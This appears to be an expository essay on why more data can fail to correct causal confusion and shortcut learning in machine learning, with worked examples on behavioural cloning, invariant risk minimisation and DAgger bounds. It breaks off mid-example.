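# Why more data can fail to correct a learner misled by its data, and how to tell helpful structure from harmful

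## What a learner takes from its data, and what "more data" can mean

A machine-learning system fits a model to a set of examples by picking up whatever regularities in them lower its error. Only some of these regularities still hold when people use the model. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of one that does not. Two neural networks with the same design learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees images of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions with little error, but on the road the network that sees the dashboard drives badly, while the other drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that sees it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

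So the network with more information drove worse. More recordings correct many errors, but whether they correct this one depends on what the new recordings contain and on the network's task.

### Fitting a model to examples

The structure in a dataset is any statistical regularity that a learner can exploit to lower its error on the training examples. The usual way of exploiting it is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on those examples. Suppose there are $n$ of them, each pairing an input $x$ with a correct output $y$, and let the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the right answer is $y$. The learner then picks

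$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

In the car example, $x$ is a camera image and $y$ records whether the driver was braking. With a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of images on which the network guesses wrong. The formula does not distinguish a pedestrian in the road from a light on the dashboard. Both predict braking, and the learner will use either or both if that lowers the average.

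The training error is the average error over the examples the learner fits. A model could reduce it to zero by memorising those examples, so practitioners keep some others back and compute the held-out error on them. With 10,000 images, they might fit the model on 8,000 and test it on the remaining 2,000. A model that has memorised its 8,000 images does badly on the other 2,000. The brake-light network does well on both sets, because the light accompanies the brake in the held-out images too.

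Held-out error is a good guide to performance in use only if the conditions of use resemble those in which the data were recorded. A difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows in pastures but fails on a cow at the beach. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass was an easy way to detect cows. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that is irrelevant to the task but predicts the right output in the training data. Computing the held-out error is enough to expose memorisation, but exposing a shortcut requires a test set that differs systematically from the training data.

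Many such correlations come from a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated without either causing the other. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients given the expensive ones will tend to have worse outcomes, because a patient's earlier health influences both the prescription and the recovery. In the driving case, de Haan and colleagues identify the confounder as the situation a moment earlier and the driver's response to it. A driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking, and that earlier braking is also why the light is on now.

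One can test whether a correlation reflects a cause by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Kaddour and colleagues use the example of an espresso machine with a barometer on its boiler. Ordinarily the reading $x$ is excellent evidence about the pressure $y$. But if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure in the boiler doesn't change. We write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ occurred, and $p(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when somebody sets $x$. For the barometer, $p(y \mid do(x)) = p(y)$, which differs from $p(y \mid x)$. The same test works on the brake light. If someone wires the bulb to a switch and flicks it on and off, a human driver will go on braking for pedestrians as before.

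Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that correlates with the right output in training but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues also call this causal misidentification. In their setting, the output is an expert's action, so the causes are whatever made the expert act.

### Learning to act

The car networks will be used to drive, so each one is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. A policy is usually written $\pi$, and a simple example is "Brake if the car ahead is closer than ten metres". Behavioural cloning obtains a policy by training a learner to predict an expert's action from what was observed. This is empirical risk minimisation with the observation as $x$ and the expert's action as $y$. Both car networks are behavioural clones. The method is attractive for practical reasons. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts learning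 from a limited set of demonstrations with trial-and-error learning, where the robot has to explore and exploration can be costly or unsafe. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, adds that cloning doesn't require the engineer to design a reward.

Cloning has a difficulty that ordinary prediction lacks, because the situations a policy meets depend on its own earlier actions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A low error over the situations the expert met therefore guarantees little about the situations the clone will bring about. For example, a cloned car that drifts half a metre to the right faces a view of the road that is missing from the recordings, because the expert never drifted. The policy's own actions are enough to produce this distribution shift, without any change in the world.

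Cloning aims at agreement with an expert. Reinforcement learning aims instead at reward, a number that scores each step. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy works through a case with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, and one that takes 17 steps has about 0.84. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$. If a policy takes the short route half the time and the long route otherwise, the value of the starting state is about 0.85.

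In most reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and observes what follows. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a high-reward policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, with no further interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare, education and robotics among its possible uses. A hospital could use its records as the log, with each entry holding a patient's condition, the treatment a doctor chose and what happened next, with a reward for recovery. The algorithm would then search for a treatment policy with a higher return than the doctors' own. Offline reinforcement learning can, as Murphy notes, make use of mediocre behaviour too, while cloning makes sense only if the people in the log acted well.

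The drawback is that the log has no outcomes for actions nobody took, and the algorithm cannot try them. How much this matters depends on the log's coverage, meaning how far it contains the situations and actions that a good policy would produce. For example, if a good policy would give a certain drug to patients over eighty but the doctors never did, the log lacks coverage of that drug for those patients.

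### Four things people call "more data"

People use "more data" to mean four kinds of addition, each of which changes something different. If a dataset were a spreadsheet, one could add rows, add columns, paste in rows from somebody else's spreadsheet, or create new rows on purpose.

| What grows | In the driving example | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same source | Another thousand hours of the same driver in the same car | Chance coincidences fade and rare situations turn up more often |
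| Variables per example | Each image now includes the dashboard | The learner has more predictors to choose from, good and bad |
| Sources in the pool | Recordings from other drivers, cars and cities | The mix of situations shifts, and the correlations shift with it |
| Data from acting or from asking an expert | The network drives, and a person labels what it encountered | Situations that the network's own actions bring about enter the data |

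The two car networks have the same recordings and the same number of images, but they differ in columns because only one gets the dashboard as input. When de Haan and colleagues write that more information can hurt, they mean more columns, and their experiments likewise add a variable to each observation.

Pooling is easy to mistake for collecting more of the same, because in both cases the row count goes up. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, separate the two, with hospitals as their instance. A hospital that has used up its own patient records can enlarge its training set only by taking records from elsewhere, and then the composition of the data changes along with its size. With $n_A$ records from hospital A and $n_B$ from hospital B, the learner trains on the mixture

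$$D = \frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\,D_A + \frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,D_B.$$

If the model will be used at hospital A, every added record from B gives more weight to B's patients and practices. The extra volume may or may not make up for that in any given case, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

A pool can also contain correlations that none of its sources had. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens with chest X-rays. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 scans, and 200 of A's and 50 of B's come from patients with pneumonia. Within either hospital, a scan's origin doesn't help identify the ill patients, since every scan has the same origin. In the pool, 12.5% of the scans show pneumonia, but the rate is 20% for scans from A and only 5% for scans from B. Scans often carry traces of the hospital they came from, such as artefacts of a particular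 scanner. A network that detects those traces can lower its training error without getting any better at recognising pneumonia.

The last row of the table covers data gathered in response to what the learner does. The best-known procedure of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). One of their tasks was steering a car in a racing game. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, DAgger runs the current policy, records the states it visits, and gets the expert's action for each state. It then adds these pairs to the dataset, fits a new policy, and repeats the cycle. For the brake-light network, the new data would soon include images with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, which the expert labels "brake". The original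 recordings contain that combination only for the first instant of each stop.

Where no expert is available, the learner can still act and record the return it gets. *LeRobot* describes robotics methods that combine stored data with new experience and let people correct the robot during training. Roboticists also call these corrections "interventions", a looser use of the word than the causal one above.

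These categories overlap in practice. A second fleet of cars with an extra camera adds rows, columns and a new source at once, so if the trained model's performance changes, its owner will have trouble telling which addition was responsible. Even another year of data from the same fleet is "more of the same" only if the routes, drivers and weather changed little.

### Why no regularity is good or bad in itself

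We can't just sort the regularities in a dataset into sound and bogus ones and delete the bogus ones, because the same regularity can be useful for one task and misleading for another. Suppose a passenger glances at the brake light on the dashboard to guess, moment by moment, whether the driver is braking. The light is close to ideal for this job. It is an effect of braking and not a cause, but that doesn't matter to the passenger, because the driver still works the pedal and the light still follows it.

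Suppose the network now controls the brake, and a pedestrian steps into the road. The brake light is off because nobody has braked yet. The network's rule is not to brake when the light is off, so the light stays off and the network continues not to brake. Only control of the brake has changed from the passenger's case; the recordings and the correlation in them are the same.

A regularity is therefore helpful or misleading only relative to some conditions of use, depending on whether relying on it improves or worsens performance there. Grass is a good cue for cows when someone is sorting a dairy farm's own photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", arguing that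 ignoring a usable predictor would be wasteful unless something in the training forbids its use. That seems right as a description of empirical risk minimisation, whose objective contains no term for performance under later conditions.

Whether structure in the data misleads a learner also depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned the location rule, which is useless once the shapes can appear anywhere. They note that a convolutional network's design would keep it from taking this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position. Anyone measuring how much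 harmful structure a dataset contains therefore has to specify the learner and the intended use.

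## What more examples cannot change: the argument for prediction

Suppose we record the driver of the brake-light car for another ten thousand hours, in the same car and on the same roads, and retrain the network. The new recordings will correct some errors. If the driver happened to brake beside three red vans in the first batch, the network may have learned to treat red vans as a sign of braking, and that coincidence will fade in a larger batch. But the link between the brake light and braking won't weaken, because the light comes on with the brake in the new recordings too.

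### Two parts of the error

Write $P$ for the source of the training data and $Q$ for the conditions of use. Let $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ over an endless supply of examples from each. Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ from a finite dataset, so empirical risk minimisation uses the average over $n$ examples instead. As $n$ grows, this average closes in on $R_P(f)$, with a gap that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Unless the family of models is so rich that some member can fit any $n$ examples by luck, the chosen model $\hat f_n$ approaches $f_P$, the best model for the source. If $f_Q$ is the best model for the conditions of use, the avoidable error in use splits in two:

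$$R_Q(\hat f_n) - R_Q(f_Q) = \underbrace{\big[R_Q(\hat f_n) - R_Q(f_P)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\big[R_Q(f_P) - R_Q(f_Q)\big]}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

More examples from the same source drive the sampling error towards zero, but they do not change the mismatch, which does not depend on $n$.

A difference between $P$ and $Q$ does not always produce a mismatch. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) separate two kinds of change. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right prediction for each input stays the same. In concept shift, the right prediction for a given input changes. A car trained mostly by day and used mostly at night may face only covariate shift, and more recordings from the same driver would then help because they would include more of the rare night scenes. Krueger and colleagues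 note that covariate shift causes trouble when data are scarce, when they miss some of the conditions of use, or when the model is too simple to fit everything at once. More data can fix scarcity, but concept shift remains no matter how much data one collects under the old relation between input and output.

### A gauge that reports the braking

Three variables are enough to produce a mismatch. Let $X$ be how urgently the road calls for braking, $A$ how hard the driver brakes, and $S$ the reading of a dashboard gauge for brake pressure, each measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose that

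$$A = X + e, \qquad S = A + h.$$

Here $e$ is whatever influences the driver but is missing from the recordings, such as a cyclist in the mirror, and $h$ is the gauge's measurement error. The variables $X$, $e$ and $h$ are independent, with variances 1, 1 and 0.25, so $A$ has variance 2 and $S$ has variance 2.25.

The learner predicts $A$ by $aX + bS$ and picks the weights with the lowest mean squared error. This is least squares, the form that empirical risk minimisation takes with a squared loss. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives one equation for $X$ and one for $S$:

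$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2.25\,b = 2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $1.25\,b = 1$, so $b = 0.8$ and $a = 0.2$. With unlimited data, the learner predicts $0.2X + 0.8S$. Its error is $0.2e - 0.8h$, with a mean square of $0.04 + 0.64 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. The causal predictor, $A = X$, has error $e$, with a mean square of 1.0. The gauge cuts the training error to a fifth because it carries information about $e$ that nothing else in the data provides.

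Now suppose that, in use, the gauge replays readings from another trip. Its variance is still 2.25, but it is now independent of $X$ and $A$. The learner's prediction is off by $0.8X + e - 0.8S$, so its mean squared error is $0.64 + 1 + 0.64 \times 2.25 = 3.08$. The causal predictor's error is still 1.0. Even always guessing the average would do better than the learner, with an error of 2.0.

This calculation does not depend on sample size. Estimates from a finite sample vary around the limiting weights, so more examples only give a more precise estimate of a weight that will do harm. If the variables are normally distributed, the estimated weight on the gauge has a standard error of about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.04 with a hundred examples and 0.004 with ten thousand.

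The example rescales one from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In their version, $X$ and $e$ both have variance $\sigma^2$ and $h$ has variance 1, so the weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, or 0.2 and 0.8 when $\sigma^2 = 4$. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider far harsher conditions of use, in which somebody sets the equivalent of the gauge to a million. Any weight on $S$ then leads to an enormous error, and only the predictor that uses $X$ alone has bounded error over all such settings.

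Later work makes the same point more generally. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves that, when some of the inputs are effects of the output, empirical risk minimisation does not recover the model one wants under changed conditions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which traces the linear model back to Wright (1921), claims that no algorithm that purely minimises training error would work here. That is true only of a learner that has both columns. Without the gauge, least squares gives $X$ a weight of 1 and has an error of 1.0 in use. But, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows in advance which column to remove.

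### Adding sources and counterexamples

Whether a second source exposes the gauge depends on how the sources differ. Arjovsky and colleagues take two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Training on each separately gives weights on $S$ of 0.91 and 0.95. Pooled in equal amounts, they behave exactly like a single source with $\sigma^2 = 15$, and the weight is 0.94. Every other mixture gives a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) assumes infinitely many examples from each of two such sources, and empirical risk minimisation still uses both variables. The best weights on the two variables differ between the sources, while the best weight on $X$ when it is used alone is 1 in both. Tests of invariance across environments use this contrast, but pooling discards it.

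A source in which the gauge has already failed is more useful. Suppose a share $q$ of the training data comes from cars whose gauges replay old readings, and the learner isn't told which cars they are. In the pooled data, the covariance of $S$ with $X$ falls from 1 to $1-q$ and its covariance with $A$ falls from 2 to $2(1-q)$. Solving the two equations again gives

$$b = \frac{1-q}{2.25-(1-q)^2}, \qquad a = 1-(1-q)\,b.$$

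| Share $q$ with a replaying gauge | Weight on $X$ | Weight on $S$ | Error where gauges work | Error where they replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More examples don't change the weight the learner gives the gauge unless they change the proportion of cars with broken gauges. If one car in a hundred has a broken gauge, a dataset of a billion examples contains ten million in which the gauge is worthless, yet the learner still gives it a weight of 0.78. Raising the proportion of counterexamples also increases the error on cars with working gauges, which has almost tripled at $q = 0.5$. Anyone who will only use the model in cars with working gauges should leave cars with broken ones out of the data.

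Krueger and colleagues make the same point in a remark on one of their theorems. They prove that if a predictor's error is equal across every possible intervention on the inputs, and as low as that equality allows, the predictor must use the true causal mechanism. In the remark, they add that empirical risk minimisation would not in general find this mechanism even with data from all those interventions, because its solution depends on how much of the data comes from each.

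Their illustration is Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues built. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Of the green digits, 80% are 5–9 in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% are in the test set. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, so colour predicts the label better in training. A model trained with ordinary empirical risk minimisation scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would get 50%. A model that saw the digits in grey scored about 73% in both. Krueger and colleagues write that the learner would still go by colour if all but a vanishing share of a dataset came from the two training sets. The top rows of the table follow the same pattern.

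### Whether the misleading feature wins, ties or loses

The gauge harms the learner because it improves the fit, but misleading features do not always do so. To see what decides the matter, let $e$ have variance $v$ and $h$ have variance $w$, with $X$ as before. The limiting weight on the gauge is then

$$b = \frac{v}{v+w}.$$

If $v$ is above zero, the gauge lowers the training error even in the limit, so more of the same data cannot stop the learner from relying on it. This happens whenever the driver responds to something the recordings leave out and the gauge reflects that response. Recording the missing cause would help because it would lower $v$. In the spreadsheet, this means adding a column, whereas more examples only add rows.

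Sometimes the misleading feature fits the data exactly as well as the cause. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, describes a person who shows a robot arm how to pick up a coffee cup. In every demonstration, a bowl stands next to the cup. The robot can copy the person by reaching for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl, and the demonstrations don't distinguish the two.

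Their argument for this uses linear algebra. Stack the inputs from all the demonstrations as the rows of a matrix $M$, and let $W^*$ be the weights that the person really uses. If one input is an exact linear function of the others, there are non-zero weights $V$ with $MV = 0$, which means that adding $V$ changes none of the predictions on the training data. (The set of all such $V$ is the null space of $M$.) Then

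$$M(W^* + V) = MW^*,$$

and $W^* + V$ fits as well as $W^*$. Each further demonstration with the bowl in its usual place adds a row to $M$, but $V$ gives zero on that row too. Once somebody moves the bowl, $V$ no longer gives zero and the predictions come apart. Dai and colleagues conclude that the learned features will fail however many demonstrations the person gives, and their remedy is to have the person mark or name the objects that matter.

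They attribute the null space to any non-zero correlation between inputs, but the argument requires exact dependence. In the gauge example, $X$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.67, and there is still exactly one best pair of weights. A single demonstration with the bowl out of place would break the tie for a noise-free linear learner, though one odd example among thousands might have little effect on a neural network.

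When several rules fit the data equally well, the learner's own bias determines which one it learns. Suppose the cup's position is $x$ and the bowl's position is recorded in units a third as large, so that it always reads $3x$. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, starts from zero and settles on the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.1 for the cup and 0.3 for the bowl. The bowl therefore contributes nine tenths of the prediction, only because its numbers are larger. The preference of neural networks is less transparent. Researchers often describe it as simplicity bias, meaning that among rules that fit equally well, training tends to find one that is simple for that network. For example, the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons sorted them by location instead of shape. Both rules would have fit more pictures of the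 same kind equally well, so adding such pictures would not have broken the tie.

More of the same data does help when the cause fits better and the learner is merely slow to find it. Suppose the driver responds to $X$ alone, so that $v = 0$, while the gauge keeps its measurement error of 0.25. The best weights are now 1 for $X$ and 0 for $S$. Gradient descent from zero still raises both weights at first, because both inputs are correlated with braking. The weight on the gauge peaks at about 0.40 and drops below 0.01 only after about twenty times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. If the learner uses each example once, more steps require more examples, so a larger dataset removes the error. In this noise-free case, more passes over the old examples would work equally well.

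Noise is another reason a learner may need a large sample to rely on a good cause. Suppose the driver's braking again includes a term $e$ with variance 1, and the gauge is replaced by a second sensor that measures $X$ itself with an error of variance 0.01. With unlimited data, the second sensor is useless because it adds nothing to $X$. But the two inputs are so alike that the estimated weight on the sensor has a standard error of about $10/\sqrt{n}$. That is 1.0 with a hundred examples, enough for a learner to rely mainly on the sensor instead of $X$, and 0.01 with a million. When experiments show confusion shrinking as a dataset grows, slow learning and this kind of sampling error are the natural explanations to check.

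If the camera images contain everything the driver responds to, a network that uses the causes of braking can fit the data at least as well as one that uses the brake light. But if the driver also reacts to sirens, the light provides information about them that the images lack, and the network will keep using the light even with unlimited recordings.

### Diverse data, shorts and ice cream

An argument from 2022 extends Krueger and colleagues' remark to very large models, which developers train on enormous and varied collections of recorded data. According to this argument, variety isn't enough to rule out surprises, even if the collection includes examples from every place where people will use the model.

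Somebody tends to wear shorts and to buy ice cream when the sun is out. A learner sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. On a sunny day in shorts, the person buys ice cream 90% of the time; on a day in shorts without sun, 25% of the time. What the learner can estimate is the overall rate on days in shorts:

$$p(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.90\; p(\text{sun} \mid \text{shorts}) + 0.25\; p(\text{no sun} \mid \text{shorts}).$$

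The argument's proponents first weighted the two rates by the plain probability of sun, but the weights have to be conditional on wearing shorts, as they are here, because sun is more likely on days when people wear shorts. Suppose half the days in a southern town are sunny, and people there wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of the rest. Then 80% of the days in shorts are sunny, and people buy ice cream on 77% of them all. The plain weights would give 57.5%, which is how often people would buy ice cream if somebody made them wear shorts every day, provided that the weather is the only common cause.

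The conclusion still holds after this repair. In a northern town with the same habits but only one sunny day in ten, the rate on days in shorts is 45%. A learner given an unlimited number of days, drawn equally from the two towns without a record of which town each came from, arrives at 66%, which is too low for the south and too high for the north. The prediction for the north is wrong even though the training data contain every kind of day that the northern town has.

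The repair makes the requirement stricter. The original version requires the place of use to be as sunny as the average training location, but two equally sunny towns can still differ in their habits. If southerners wore shorts regardless of the weather, their rate would fall from 77% to 57.5% without any change in the sunshine.

With a label for the town, the learner could predict 77% in one town and 45% in the other, and a column for the weather would improve its predictions further. The proponents accept this, and their claim is about pooled data without such labels. But a label corrects only the forecast. A learner that knows the town may still treat shorts as a reason people buy ice cream, and it would then be wrong about what happens if somebody hands out free shorts. Shorts probably have only a weak effect, perhaps even a slightly negative one, since a person in shorts is cooler.

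The argument then turns to large models. Their training data leave out many causes, so no model can bring its training error to zero. Correlations like the one between shorts and ice cream lower the error further, so a model that minimises error will use them. Some of those correlations fail when people use the model in interactive settings, where its own outputs help create situations that the training data lack.

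### Objections and replies

One critic objects that a deep network isn't limited to the columns in its data, because it can infer hidden variables from their effects. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together, it can infer a common cause such as sunshine. The critic points to Mendel, who worked out that heredity has discrete factors without ever observing one. The reply is that a model trained on static data can hypothesise such variables but can't know which are correct without labels or interventions, and that Mendel had to intervene to make his discovery.

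For prediction, I think the critic has a better case than this reply allows, and the gauge example shows both its strength and its limit. Suppose other columns let the learner work out 90% of the variance of $e$. With only 0.1 unexplained, the weight on the gauge drops from 0.8 to $0.1/0.35 \approx 0.29$. At 99% it is 0.04. A large and varied dataset may well contain enough traces to achieve this for many hidden causes. The more the learner can infer, the less it relies on the misleading feature, but it stops relying on it entirely only if nothing is left unexplained. The critic concedes a further limit, which is that Mendel's inference did not enable anyone to change a gene.

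Other critics argue that models can learn about causes from text. People discuss causes in conversation and in scientific papers, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides. Most people who know these things also learned them from books. The proponents agree that models will probably learn to imitate talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubt that the ability will be robust, and they treat whether a model uses the same knowledge in its own internal reasoning as a separate question. In another exchange, someone observes that babies learn about causes by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, which a text model cannot do. The reply is that such play teaches basic physics, but adults without training in statistics still make spurious causal inferences about more complicated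 matters. How much weight the objection about text deserves is an empirical question. The limit argument doesn't settle it, because the calculation above assumed that the learner had no information about $Q$, and a sentence stating that gauges can break is, in effect, such information.

The third objection appeals to compression. A model that predicts well can also encode its data briefly. The critic expects shallow patterns to contribute little to compression, so as models grow and compress better, they should discard the link from shorts to ice cream and keep the true structure. The proponents had already called such hopes speculative, though they did not dismiss them.

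In the gauge example, dropping the gauge raises the error from 0.2 to 1.0, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 5 \approx 1.16$ bits per example under a normal distribution. Storing the weight on the gauge takes a fixed number of bits, however many examples there are, so more data strengthens the case for keeping it. The objection does hold where the misleading feature predicts no better than the cause, since a preference for short descriptions can then favour the cause. It can also hold indirectly, if better compression leads the model to infer the sunshine.

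The argument is about models that learn entirely offline, from a fixed collection of data. This premise is out of date, because frontier models now also go through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for instance, said in 2024 that it had trained its o1 model this way. The proponents themselves said the most important and least certain point in their case was whether later training can override the correlations a model has already absorbed. They warned that further training with the same objective on newer recordings might only replace old spurious correlations with new ones. They were more hopeful about continual training on data from the model's own interactions, though they thought it might be slow and dangerous.

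*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a forum comment, makes a version of this argument, suggesting that developers may have been scaling the wrong thing. According to the comment, a model that predicts a static dataset learns $p(x \mid y)$, but a model that has to deal with users and the world needs $p(x \mid do(a))$, the distribution of what follows when it takes action $a$.

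## What more recorded behaviour cannot change: the argument for decisions

In the gauge example, the mismatch came from outside the learner. A cloned policy can also create a mismatch through its own actions, as the car does when it drifts half a metre to the right. The possible harm grows with the length of the trip.

### How mistakes add up over a trip

Suppose a trip consists of $T$ decisions, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a trip under policy $\pi$. The expert's policy $\pi^*$ always chooses the same action in the same situation. The clone $\hat\pi$ would choose a different action at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps on the expert's trips.

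Until its first disagreement with the expert, the clone meets the same situations as the expert would. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a disagreement at step $t$ of an expert's trip. The chance that the clone's first disagreement comes at step $t$ is then at most $\epsilon_t$. The recordings don't cover what happens afterwards, so the clone may incur the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Adding up the possibilities gives

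$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon.$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* credits this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and cites problems in which the loss grows with the square of $T$. Suppose a clone errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets back on course after an error. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off course on a 100-step trip and 18.8 on a 200-step trip, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

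DAgger, which asks the expert to label the situations that the learner's own driving produces, has a better bound. Now let $\epsilon$ be the rate of disagreement on the learner's own trips, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with a trip that the learner drives entirely, and hand the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert drives all of it. Each handover affects the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. The $T$ handovers together give

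$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

With the same error rate and $u = 1$, the loss is at most 0.1 on the 100-step trip and 0.2 on the 200-step trip.

It is hard to find a policy with a low error on its own trips, because the trips change whenever the policy does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the average error over DAgger's rounds of retraining approaches $\epsilon_N$, the error that the best single policy would have had on all the situations visited. At least one of the policies does no worse than the average, so its error on its own trips is about $\epsilon_N$. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

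The linear bound is useful only if $u$ is small. If a pedestrian is fifty metres away and the learner goes a tenth of a second without braking, an expert who then takes over can still stop in time. At one metre, the expert can't. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The bound also depends on $\epsilon_N$, which stays high if no available policy can reproduce the expert's choices.

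### A narrower gap between recordings and queries

For over a decade, these two bounds supported the view that cloning is inherently worse than querying the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from the choice of loss and the analysis.

They consider $n$ recorded trips, a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, and a total reward per trip between 0 and $R$. The classical argument bounds the clone's error per step by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, and its shortfall in reward by $RT$ times that. If each step carries a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues train the clone with the log loss instead, which charges it $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is then at most

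$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

A factor of $T$ disappears because the log losses over a trip add up to the log loss for its whole sequence of actions, so minimising them fits entire trips. In the classical argument, $\log|\Pi|/n$ bounds the error at a typical step, and this is multiplied by $T$ to bound the chance of an error somewhere in the trip. Under the log loss, a bound of the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$ applies directly to the chance of any error in the whole trip. That chance is the same whether the expert or the clone is driving, because their trips coincide up to the first disagreement. A trip with an error loses at most $R$.

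This result requires that the expert be deterministic, that $\Pi$ contain the expert's policy (realisability), and that the policies share parameters across steps, as a single neural network does when it makes every decision. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, so the quadratic dependence returns and DAgger can again do better. If the expert acts randomly, the number of trips needed may have to grow with $T^2$, and querying the expert does not in general avoid this.

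Where the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues also prove that no querying method can improve on the new bound for every class of policies. Queries can still help in particular problems, such as one they construct in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the second is easy. A learner that can query may give up on copying the first move and learn to correct the damage at the second. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow on a bracket-matching task, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex network.

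The expert and clone in these experiments had the same network design and the same inputs. On a real road, realisability is the condition most likely to fail. A driver who reacts to sirens follows a policy that no network without a microphone can represent. The classical bound then includes an extra term, $RT$ times the best achievable error, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

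Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which unlimited recordings leave a clone no better than a coin toss. Drones film cars on a motorway from above. The films show the positions and speeds of the cars, $Z$, but not the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver uses too. Let every variable be 0 or 1, and write $\oplus$ for "exclusive or", which equals 1 when its two arguments differ. $Z$ and $U$ are independent coin tosses, $X$ is the driver's action and $Y$ is the reward:

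$$L = Z\oplus U,\qquad X = Z\oplus L\oplus 1,\qquad Y = X\oplus Z\oplus L.$$

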